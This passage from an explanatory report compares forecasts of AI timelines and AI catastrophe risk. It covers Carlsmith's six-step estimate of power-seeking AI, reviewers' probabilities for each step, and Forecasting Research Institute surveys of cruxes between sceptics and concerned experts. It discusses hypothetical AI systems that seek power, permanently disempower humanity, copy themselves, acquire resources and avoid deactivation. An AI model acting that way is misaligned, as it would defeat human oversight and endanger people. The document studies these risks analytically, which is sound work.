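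Kwa removed the disputed curve in the time horizon and still got the early 2030s, which is good evidence that the date does not depend on the curve. It is weaker evidence that the date is right. Kwa built the model from the AI Futures Model, took some parameter values from other timelines models and chose a path for computing power that approximates theirs after 2030. Kwa also could not test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. Like the climate models with similar baselines, the two models share causal assumptions, in this case that AI research needs labour and computing power and that AI can increasingly supply the labour.

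### Forecasters who tell a different causal story

People who expect advanced AI much later often reject that story, or accept only part of it. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) most clearly separates automating AI research from reaching superintelligence. METR's report concerns how far AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the next step, from the superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, as one more research milestone. Many people with long timelines think that step depends on something else, such as collecting data in fields outside AI, which greater intelligence alone does not speed up. They can therefore accept every number in METR's report and keep the same date for superintelligence.

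Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no sign of a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) This finding is evidence against a bottleneck within AI research, but it has no bearing on medicine or manufacturing. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck outside AI research plausible but has not studied it closely, so the argument shows where evidence is missing but does not provide a later date.

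Tadepalli also disputes part of the evidence for the early dates. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause of the acceleration, but growth in the computing power used for experiments could still be a likely cause. If it is, AI contributed less than 80% of the acceleration, and the November result differed less from the model's prediction than its builders thought.

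Naam disputes the measurements. Besides the gap between benchmark horizons and real work described earlier, he calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario put the horizon at more than 110 times what OpenAI and Google found inside their own companies, and that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. A model can easily account for the gap in horizon length. If the real horizon is 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, the model needs five more doublings, which add 28 months at a constant 5.5 months each, or about half a year if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The slower growth is a more serious problem for the models because it suggests that benchmark scores and useful work do not rise together. If they don't, no requirement stated in benchmark terms would give the right date.

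One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post, who had managed change in several industries, expected most companies to take a generation to adopt AI, mainly because they are content with things as they are. Even if this is right, an Automated Coder could still arrive in 2028, since the milestone needs only one AI company to use it. Forecasts of economic growth depend heavily on how quickly companies adopt AI, but the dates from timeline models depend on it only indirectly, through the money that pays for computing power.

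The wider economy's indirect effect on AI progress could still matter, though neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model includes it. Epoch AI's model GATE does, and it gives 2034 for AGI with its median settings. A crude extrapolation of revenue shows how much the speed of adoption could matter. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, by the end of 2031. If slow adoption held growth to a doubling each year, it would get there in 2038.

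### When a parameter switches a mechanism off

Many of these disputes seem structural when people argue about them, but in a model they become different values of a parameter. The clearest example is the parameter for the difficulty of doublings. Kokotajlo and the physicist disagree about whether the trend can shoot to infinity, and on the website this is a choice between setting that parameter to 0.9 or to 1.

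An assumption that had gone unnoticed in the AI 2027 model also corresponds to a value in Kwa's equation, β = 0. Dividing S′ by S shows that software grows at a rate equal to research effort times S^(−β). If β is 0, doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate, as the old model assumed. If β is above 0, every gain in efficiency makes the next one harder, and software's growth rate eventually settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β, regardless of earlier one-off boosts. The AI Futures Project described its correction as taking a missing cause into account, but in Kwa's notation the correction only raises β above 0.

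Forecasts of full automation also depend on the assumed ceiling on the share of coding tasks that AI can do. In the AI Futures Model, this share follows an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105%, a figure METR calls somewhat arbitrary. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the higher ceiling ensures that AI can do all the tasks at some finite level of ability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation without reaching it. Someone who thinks that 5% of the work will always need a person would set the ceiling at 95%. AI could then speed up the work by at most 20 times, because the remaining 5% would still go at human speed, and the forecast for the Automated Coder, as defined, could change from 2030 to never.

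In a model general enough to contain both sides' views, an analyst who classifies differences by where they appear in the code will call almost all of them inputs. It is more useful to ask whether the two values lie on either side of a point where the model's behaviour changes qualitatively. Doubling times of 4 and 5.5 months give different dates for the same future, but difficulties of 0.9 and 1 give different futures, and averaging them to 0.95 describes neither person's view. For differences of the second kind, it is better to report a date for each mechanism and the probability each forecaster gives that mechanism.

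Differences between the models' mechanisms are also harder to settle by measurement, because the mechanisms produce similar data until late in the process. An exponential trend and one that shortens each doubling by 10% are hard to tell apart after two or three doublings, when the measurements can shift by half. In December 2025 Kokotajlo feared that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because building long tasks and timing people on them is expensive. It might then be impossible to tell whether horizons were heading towards infinity or still growing at a steady pace.

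## Splitting an AI risk estimate into steps

Anyone can rerun a timeline model with someone else's settings, but most forecasts of catastrophe from AI don't come from a model. The closest substitute is a list of events that would all have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, with a probability for each. Multiplying the probabilities gives the forecaster's estimate of the risk, and comparing two people's lists shows which events they disagree about.

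### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith drew up the best-documented list of steps while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one route to existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could reach. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would involve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

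Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers agreed to have their comments published, most with their own probabilities for the six steps. The deadline for every step is 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Daniel Kokotajlo was among the most worried reviewers, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, was among the least.

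| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 77% | 30% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% |
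| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 43.5% | 0.4% |

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given that one. Applying this rule repeatedly gives

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

where P is the probability of catastrophe by this route and each p is the probability of a step given all the earlier ones. The formula is exact if the probabilities really are conditional in this way.

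### Why the logarithm divides exactly

Kokotajlo's product is 108 times Garfinkel's. Because both are products of the same six steps, the ratio between them is also a product:

P(K) / P(G) = (77/30) × (90/80) × (75/15) × (90/50) × (95/30) × (98/75) ≈ 108.

Replacing Garfinkel's 15% for step 3 with Kokotajlo's 75% multiplies the estimate by five, wherever the swap comes in the sequence. In percentage points, the same swap adds 1.6 points to the estimate if it comes first and 35 if it comes last. Nora and Karl ran into this problem of order, and working with ratios avoids it.

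Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step receives a definite share of the gap without any averaging over orders:

log [P(K) / P(G)] = Σ log [pᵢ(K) / pᵢ(G)].

The natural logarithm of 108 is 4.68. Step 3 contributes log 5, or 1.61, which is 34% of the total. The same calculation works for any two people who have filled in the list. The shares below are rounded to whole numbers.

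| Step | Factor, Kokotajlo over Garfinkel | Share of that gap | Share, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith | Share, Carlsmith and Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 2.57 | 20% | 8% | 30% |
| 2. Incentives | 1.13 | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 5.00 | 34% | 29% | 39% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 1.80 | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 3.17 | 25% | 40% | 11% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 1.31 | 6% | 1% | 9% |

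Combining two steps into one adds their shares and doesn't change the shares of the other steps. With the Shapley values for Nora and Karl, however, treating two components as one changed the share of the third.

Carlsmith and Garfinkel differ mostly over whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and whether safe ones will be much harder to build. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers would find it easy to select for behaviour that isn't power-seeking. Carlsmith and Kokotajlo nearly agree about feasibility but differ most over whether disempowerment would follow a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gives this a 40% chance, because he compares that much damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world. Kokotajlo, who was pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond, gives it 95%.

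Using a logarithmic scale affects which disagreements count as large. Going from 0.4% to 4% is as big a step on this scale as going from 4% to 40%, though a government would probably care much more about the second. The scale also makes ordinary wavering look large. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient, a tenfold range that is close to the size of the gap between his estimate and Garfinkel's. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%, although the report's probabilities for the six steps are still those from 2021.

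### The other reviewers

The table below shows the remaining reviews that gave a figure for nearly every step, along with the reviewers' own overall estimates. The superforecaster row gives medians from a group of 21 that the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
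| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
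| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Lifland, Levinstein, Nanda and Kokotajlo all ended up above Carlsmith's 5%, largely because each gave higher probabilities to alignment being hard (step 3) and to failures growing into disempowerment (step 5). The reviewers below 5% had more varied reasons. Wallace and Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to arrive later, the software engineer thought early warnings would prevent very costly failures, and Thorstad doubted both that alignment would be the problem Carlsmith describes and that disempowerment would be permanent.

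The same overall estimate can hide large disagreements. Wallace and the engineer both gave 2%, but Wallace thought there was a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 95% chance of serious failures if the first three steps held, while the engineer put these at 90% and 10%. They differed by a factor of roughly nine on each step, in opposite directions, so the differences largely cancel. Evidence that such systems were close would have raised Wallace's estimate several times over but barely changed the engineer's.

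The superforecasters gave each of the first three steps a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that APS systems are feasible, wanted and hard to align, against Carlsmith's 21%. But their medians for the last three steps multiply to 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 25%. Even if they had agreed with Carlsmith on the first three steps, their overall figure would still have been a fiftieth of Carlsmith's.

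Step 6 is more a value judgment than a forecast, since it concerns the value of a future in which people have permanently lost power. The superforecasters gave it 40% and Carlsmith gave it 95%, a difference that accounts for more than a quarter of the net gap by the logarithmic measure. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the step as substantially a question of ethics, and so a poor place to defer to people whose expertise is in prediction. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, thinking that the AI systems' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than human ones.

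### Other routes to catastrophe

The product covers only catastrophes in which all six steps happen. Developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Systems that nobody would choose to deploy might get out by accident, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith accepts that the product is therefore a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for these cases. The adjusted estimate still leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power or do enormous harm.

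Multiplying the six steps can leave out risk from other routes. In a review, Lifland put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 30% by the six-step route and about 35–40% by any route. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%. The difference may reflect other routes, or doubts about multiplying. Either way, an analyst can include it as a seventh factor of 1.5 (65 / 43.5), which accounts for 8% of the gap with Garfinkel on a log scale if Garfinkel's estimate needs no correction. Leaving this factor out would explain only the gap between the two products, which differs from the gap between the two overall estimates.

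### More steps, lower answers

Someone who won't give any step more than an 80% chance will give a catastrophe that requires six steps at most a 26% chance (0.8⁶), and one that requires ten steps at most 11%. A persuasive writer could make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Critics of such estimates call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thinks 5% is much too low, and argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If humanity has to clear six hurdles and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance, survival gets 26% and catastrophe 74%. The same reluctance to be confident then yields a high risk estimate instead of a low one, because the forecaster listed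 the steps to survival rather than the steps to catastrophe.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post that introduced the report, pointed out that an estimate of 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the commenter like a lot of confidence. Carlsmith replied that refusing to break a claim into parts is also risky, because it can hide how many things the claim requires.

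Carlsmith also tried other versions. One has three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and gives 4.6%. Another asks for the probability that each step *fails*, and implies about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that these are weak tests, because someone who has spent months thinking in six steps will tend to make the totals match. The version about failure also doesn't answer Soares, who wants a list of things that all have to go right. It uses the same six steps, and humanity is saved if any one of them fails.

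The superforecasters offer a better test, since Good Judgment asked them to compare the product of their steps with a direct estimate. The group's direct estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying its medians. That factor of five may not be the size of the fallacy, because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products through arithmetic alone. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions with 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. To measure the fallacy, an analyst has to compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate.

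### Steps that depend on each other

Each probability in the chain should assume that the earlier steps have happened, but people may not fully make that assumption. If they instead answer partly based on the world they expect, their estimates won't fully account for factors the steps share.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI. Two bad events each have a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one, and are independent within each world. Each event has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these chances gives 25%. The correct chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%, because one bad event is strong evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance of the other to 82%. With three such events, multiplying the overall chances gives 12.5%, while the correct figure is 36.5%.

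Carlsmith made some allowance for this. The estimate for costly failures is as high as 65% because it is conditional on developers already building systems that are tempting to deploy and hard to make safe. Kokotajlo thought that much of the remaining optimism at several steps depended on a single hope, that early and limited failures ("warning shots") would alert people in time to prevent worse ones. If that hope is mistaken, steps 3, 4 and 5 all become more likely. These steps account for 85% of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Carlsmith's estimates, so splitting the estimate into steps could make what is largely one disagreement look like three.

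Nanda proposed giving warning shots their own step, which would help. Reviewers would then state the shared belief once, and could give separate later probabilities for worlds with and without a warning shot.

### Entries close to zero

Thorstad's product is 233,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. On a log scale, step 3, where Thorstad gave 0.1% and Carlsmith 40%, accounts for 48% of the gap, and step 5 for another 35%. If Thorstad had given 1% for step 3, its share would have fallen to 37% and step 5 would have become the main source of disagreement. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe 0.1% or 1%, and the survey of college graduates described earlier shows how much a question's format can change people's estimates of very small probabilities.

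Thorstad's 0.1% also dominates other comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, Thorstad is more than twice as far from Garfinkel as Garfinkel is from Kokotajlo, although Thorstad and Garfinkel differ by less than half a percentage point and Garfinkel and Kokotajlo differ by 43. Averaging the logarithms across all the reviewers would produce a result that mostly reflects Thorstad's estimate. An estimate of zero would make the calculation impossible, and the second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, came close to zero by writing "<<1%" for disempowerment.

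One remedy is to ask which steps would have to change to raise the estimate to a level that matters. Replacing Thorstad's figure for step 3 with Carlsmith's 40% would bring Thorstad's total to only 0.009%. Using Carlsmith's figure for step 5 as well would bring it to 0.7%, and adding step 2 would bring it to 2.8%. Changing one step isn't enough, and this holds whether the original entry was 0.1% or 1%. An analyst could also report the gaps between the two accounts in percentage points, using Shapley values so that the results don't depend on the order in which the steps are changed.

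### Reviewers who reject the chain

Several reviewers disagreed with how Carlsmith set up the problem. Garfinkel was sceptical of the claim that agents with almost any goal would find power useful, at least as the report stated it, and was wary of describing AI systems in terms of "objectives" at all. Wallace suspected that nobody could build APS systems without coming to understand their goals, which would make steps 1 and 3 parts of the same achievement. These disagreements concern model structure, but reviewers could only express them on the form as low probabilities, so they appear in the logarithmic split as differences in inputs.

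The same thing happened in timeline models when one setting of a parameter switched off accelerating progress, and the remedy suggested there applies here too. A reviewer could replace the single figure for step 3 with the probability that the disputed mechanism works as Carlsmith describes and the probability of step 3 if it does. Thorstad's 0.1% could mean a 0.2% chance that power-seeking arises in this way and a 50% chance of step 3 if it does, or it could mean 10% and 1% respectively. Different evidence would change a reviewer's mind in each case.

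Sometimes the two sides can find a shorter chain that both accept. Soares declined to fill in all six steps and gave three probabilities instead: 85% that APS systems are feasible by 2070, 95% that they are hard to align if feasible, and 95% that catastrophe follows if both are true. Carlsmith's three-step version has the same structure, so the two estimates can be compared. Soares's product is 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's 4.6%. Feasibility accounts for 9% of the gap, alignment for 35%, and whether misaligned systems lead to catastrophe for 55%. The shorter chain gives less detail, but neither has to answer questions he thinks are badly posed.

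### Risk under slow and rapid progress

Carlsmith's first step is about timing rather than danger: whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070. Dividing each total by the probability assigned to that step gives the risk if they are. Kokotajlo's figure becomes 57% and Garfinkel's 1.4%. The ratio between them falls from 108 to 42, so most of the disagreement remains.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has made a similar separation with a larger group. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a wave of the survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It counted as a global catastrophe any event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists forecast the chance of one directly caused by AI, both for the scenario of slow AI progress by 2030 and for the rapid one. Their unconditional forecasts appear in *Automating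 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Caused by AI, all things considered | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, all things considered | | 4.2% | 10% |

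Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some of the variation between experts comes from definitions. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the non-AI risks were substantial.

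A forecaster's overall risk is

risk = r × (risk if progress is rapid) + (1 − r) × (risk otherwise),

where r is the probability of rapid progress. In LEAP's February wave the median AI expert put r at 23%. If the risk for slow progress stands in for every other case, the formula gives 0.29% by 2030, 1.9% by 2050 and 3.8% by 2100, fairly close to the medians people gave directly. The figures need not match exactly, since medians don't combine like averages and the moderate scenario presumably carries a risk between the other two.

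If two experts accept the panel's conditional forecasts but one puts r at 10% and the other at 50%, their estimates for 2100 would be 2.8% and 6%. Even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates would differ by a factor of five. Pace matters more here than it did for economic growth, but this difference is far too small to explain a gap like the one between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. To differ that much, experts would have to disagree about how dangerous a given level of AI would be, or about how the world would respond.

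The separation is cleanest for 2030 because the scenarios, like those in the economists' survey, stop there. The 2% risk by 2100 after slow progress therefore includes the possibility of superhuman systems in the 2040s. This may be why the ratio between the rapid and slow forecasts is more than 12 for 2030 and only 5 for the later dates. The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree within each scenario. Measuring that requires each person's odds for the scenarios and the same person's conditional forecasts, as in the variance split of the economists' answers.

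The Forecasting Research Institute now also puts such questions to AI models. In September 2026, the median estimate from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The 2050 median was three times the experts' figure, and the individual models' estimates for that date ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models raised their 2030 estimates by a factor of 1.42 when asked to assume that the best AI system six months later would score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts on an index of capabilities.

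In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the human panel both said that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The remaining disagreement seems to be over whether a catastrophe would ever reach the threshold of 10% of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first, a hope that Kokotajlo had questioned when reviewing Carlsmith. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

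## Finding the questions that divide two camps

Splitting a risk estimate into steps shows where two people disagree, but events will not settle most of Carlsmith's steps for decades. Learning sooner which side is closer to the truth requires a crux, a question that the next few years will answer and whose answer would change someone's forecast on the ultimate question. In most of what follows, the ultimate question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A possible crux is whether an AI system will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Researchers judge a crux by its value of information (VOI) to one person and its value of discrimination (VOD) for a pair of people, and a crux can score well on one and badly on the other.

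### What one person expects to learn

A crux is worth little to someone who is already nearly sure of the answer, even if a surprise would transform their forecast. VOI therefore weighs each possible change of mind by its probability. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the uncertainty a person has now minus the uncertainty the person expects to have after learning the answer:

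VOI = H(p) − [ q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀) ]

H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

Here p is the person's probability for the ultimate question, q is the probability that the crux happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts the person would give for the ultimate question if the crux does happen and if it doesn't. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The base of the logarithm only sets the units, and the figures below use base 10.

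In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a concerned forecaster and a sceptic. Each has a crux about as informative as the best one found by the typical member of that camp in the study.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
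| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Expected entropy after the answer | 0.2315 | 0.0221 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |

A forecaster would learn the most from the answer to the ultimate question itself, which would remove all the entropy in the fifth row. The concerned forecaster's crux provides about 5% of that maximum and the sceptic's about 9%. In absolute terms, the concerned forecaster still learns over five times as much, because the sceptic is already 99% sure and has little left to learn.

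Each person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. The concerned forecaster's 25%, for example, must equal 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%. This limits how far anyone can expect to change their mind. Even an open-minded sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or above.

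### Why learning a lot may not bring two people together

Suppose the crux in the table is the same question for both forecasters. If the event happens, their forecasts will be 6.2% and 3.37%, 2.8 points apart. If it doesn't, their forecasts will be 29.7% and 0.41%, 29.3 points apart. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as their current gap.

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each answer to the crux, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So if two forecasters give the crux the same probability, the average difference between their later forecasts must equal the difference today. They can't expect the answer to narrow the gap between them, even if it would change both forecasts a lot. If one answer would put the sceptic above the concerned forecaster, the expected gap would be wider than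 today's.

VOD makes the comparison on a logarithmic scale. Rosenberg and colleagues ask what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right, using a score based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. For forecasts a and b, the two gains add up to

J(a, b) = (a − b) × log [ odds(a) / odds(b) ],

where odds(a) is a / (1 − a). VOD is J now minus the expected J after the crux. A positive value means that the pair expects to disagree less, which makes the question a convergent crux, and a negative value makes it a divergent one. The two people may give the crux different probabilities, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine them by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

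For the pair in the table, J is 0.364 now, 0.008 if the crux happens and 0.589 if it doesn't. The expected J is 0.473, so VOD is −0.109 and expected disagreement grows by 30%. The gap stays at 24 percentage points, but in the most likely result one forecast is 72 times the other, up from 25 times.

A crux can bring two people's forecasts together only if they disagree about whether it will happen and roughly agree about what it would mean. This one lacks both properties. Rosenberg and colleagues invent a pair, Alice and Bob, who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about whether that growth will happen, so once 2030 comes, both will say 90% or both will say less than 1%.

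### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes like Alice and Bob's. Specialists and superforecasters had ended its 2022 tournament far apart on AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion during the tournament had not materially changed either side's views. The new project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. The institute released its report on the project in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

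The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or at least a million years with a population below a million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, which also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power.

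Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

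The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers then chose four for longer forecasts of about an hour. Each participant gave the probability that the crux would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the crux did not happen, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the overall forecast.

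| Median chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring, so news events caused much of this small convergence.

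### Whether they had misunderstood each other

After the 2022 tournament, some critics thought the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this explanation for the disagreement. In a survey at the end of their study, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the arguments each camp listed for the other side largely matched those the other side listed for itself.

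The arguments listed for the two cases can look alike. Sceptics argued that extinction would need many things to go wrong in a short time, while a concerned participant argued that avoiding it would need many things to go right. Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's chain of steps. Both camps understood that killing every human would be hard and that nobody yet knows how to align powerful AI, but they weighed these points differently.

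Someone can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and the researchers accept that deeper understanding may take longer. But the stalemate is not unusual for adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars in other fields about their own collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

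### The best crux before 2030

There was also little support for the explanation that the camps disagreed about the next few years and would converge once those years had passed. For the typical pair, the question expected to produce the most convergence was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

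Eleven people in each camp make 121 possible pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for each pair and picked the middle one, whom they call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 31.5% | 15.0% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
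| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of the odds gives the crux a 22.2% chance, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap in points and report that the gap falls from 22.7 to 21.48. Averaging the two gaps that could remain once the crux resolves, weighted by their probabilities, gives 21.7. The crux is therefore expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

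That point comes entirely from Yael's forecast, since Blake's hardly moves either way. By Yael's own probabilities, Yael's average later forecast is still 22.9%. The expected fall appears only because the calculation uses the combined 22.2% probability that AI shows these abilities by 2030, which is lower than Yael's. Even if Yael adopted Blake's 15% probability, Yael's forecast would fall only to 21.1%. Most of the gap would remain because Yael would still see a 19% chance of catastrophe if AI showed no such abilities by then.

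The same question would resolve more of the disagreement between a pair whose answers to it are further apart. Flint, a sceptic, gives it a 1% chance and Riley, from the concerned group, gives it 55%, and it would resolve 23% of their disagreement. One of the two versions of this question was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, and no other question was for more than seven.

The question expected to push the two forecasters furthest apart was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own probability of catastrophe had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance. Riley's own probability of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 15% if it happened and rise to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so Riley and Claire expect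 their estimates to end up further apart.

These results suggest that, for camps like these, a question scores well as a convergent crux when the absence of a dramatic event would reassure the concerned group, and badly when it would worry them. The sceptics usually give dramatic events lower probabilities, so combining the camps' odds pulls the shared probability towards the event not happening.

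### Different questions for different camps

Ranking the questions by VOI produced quite different lists for the two camps. For the sceptics, the near-term question with the highest VOI was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was the question about the five alignment researchers. Each camp would therefore learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would not change their view at all.

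A crux about other experts' opinions may be less tribal than it looks. If experts whose reasoning someone trusts change their minds, they have probably learned something new, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a more likely explanation than tribalism. But it would still be necessary to find out what would change those experts' minds.

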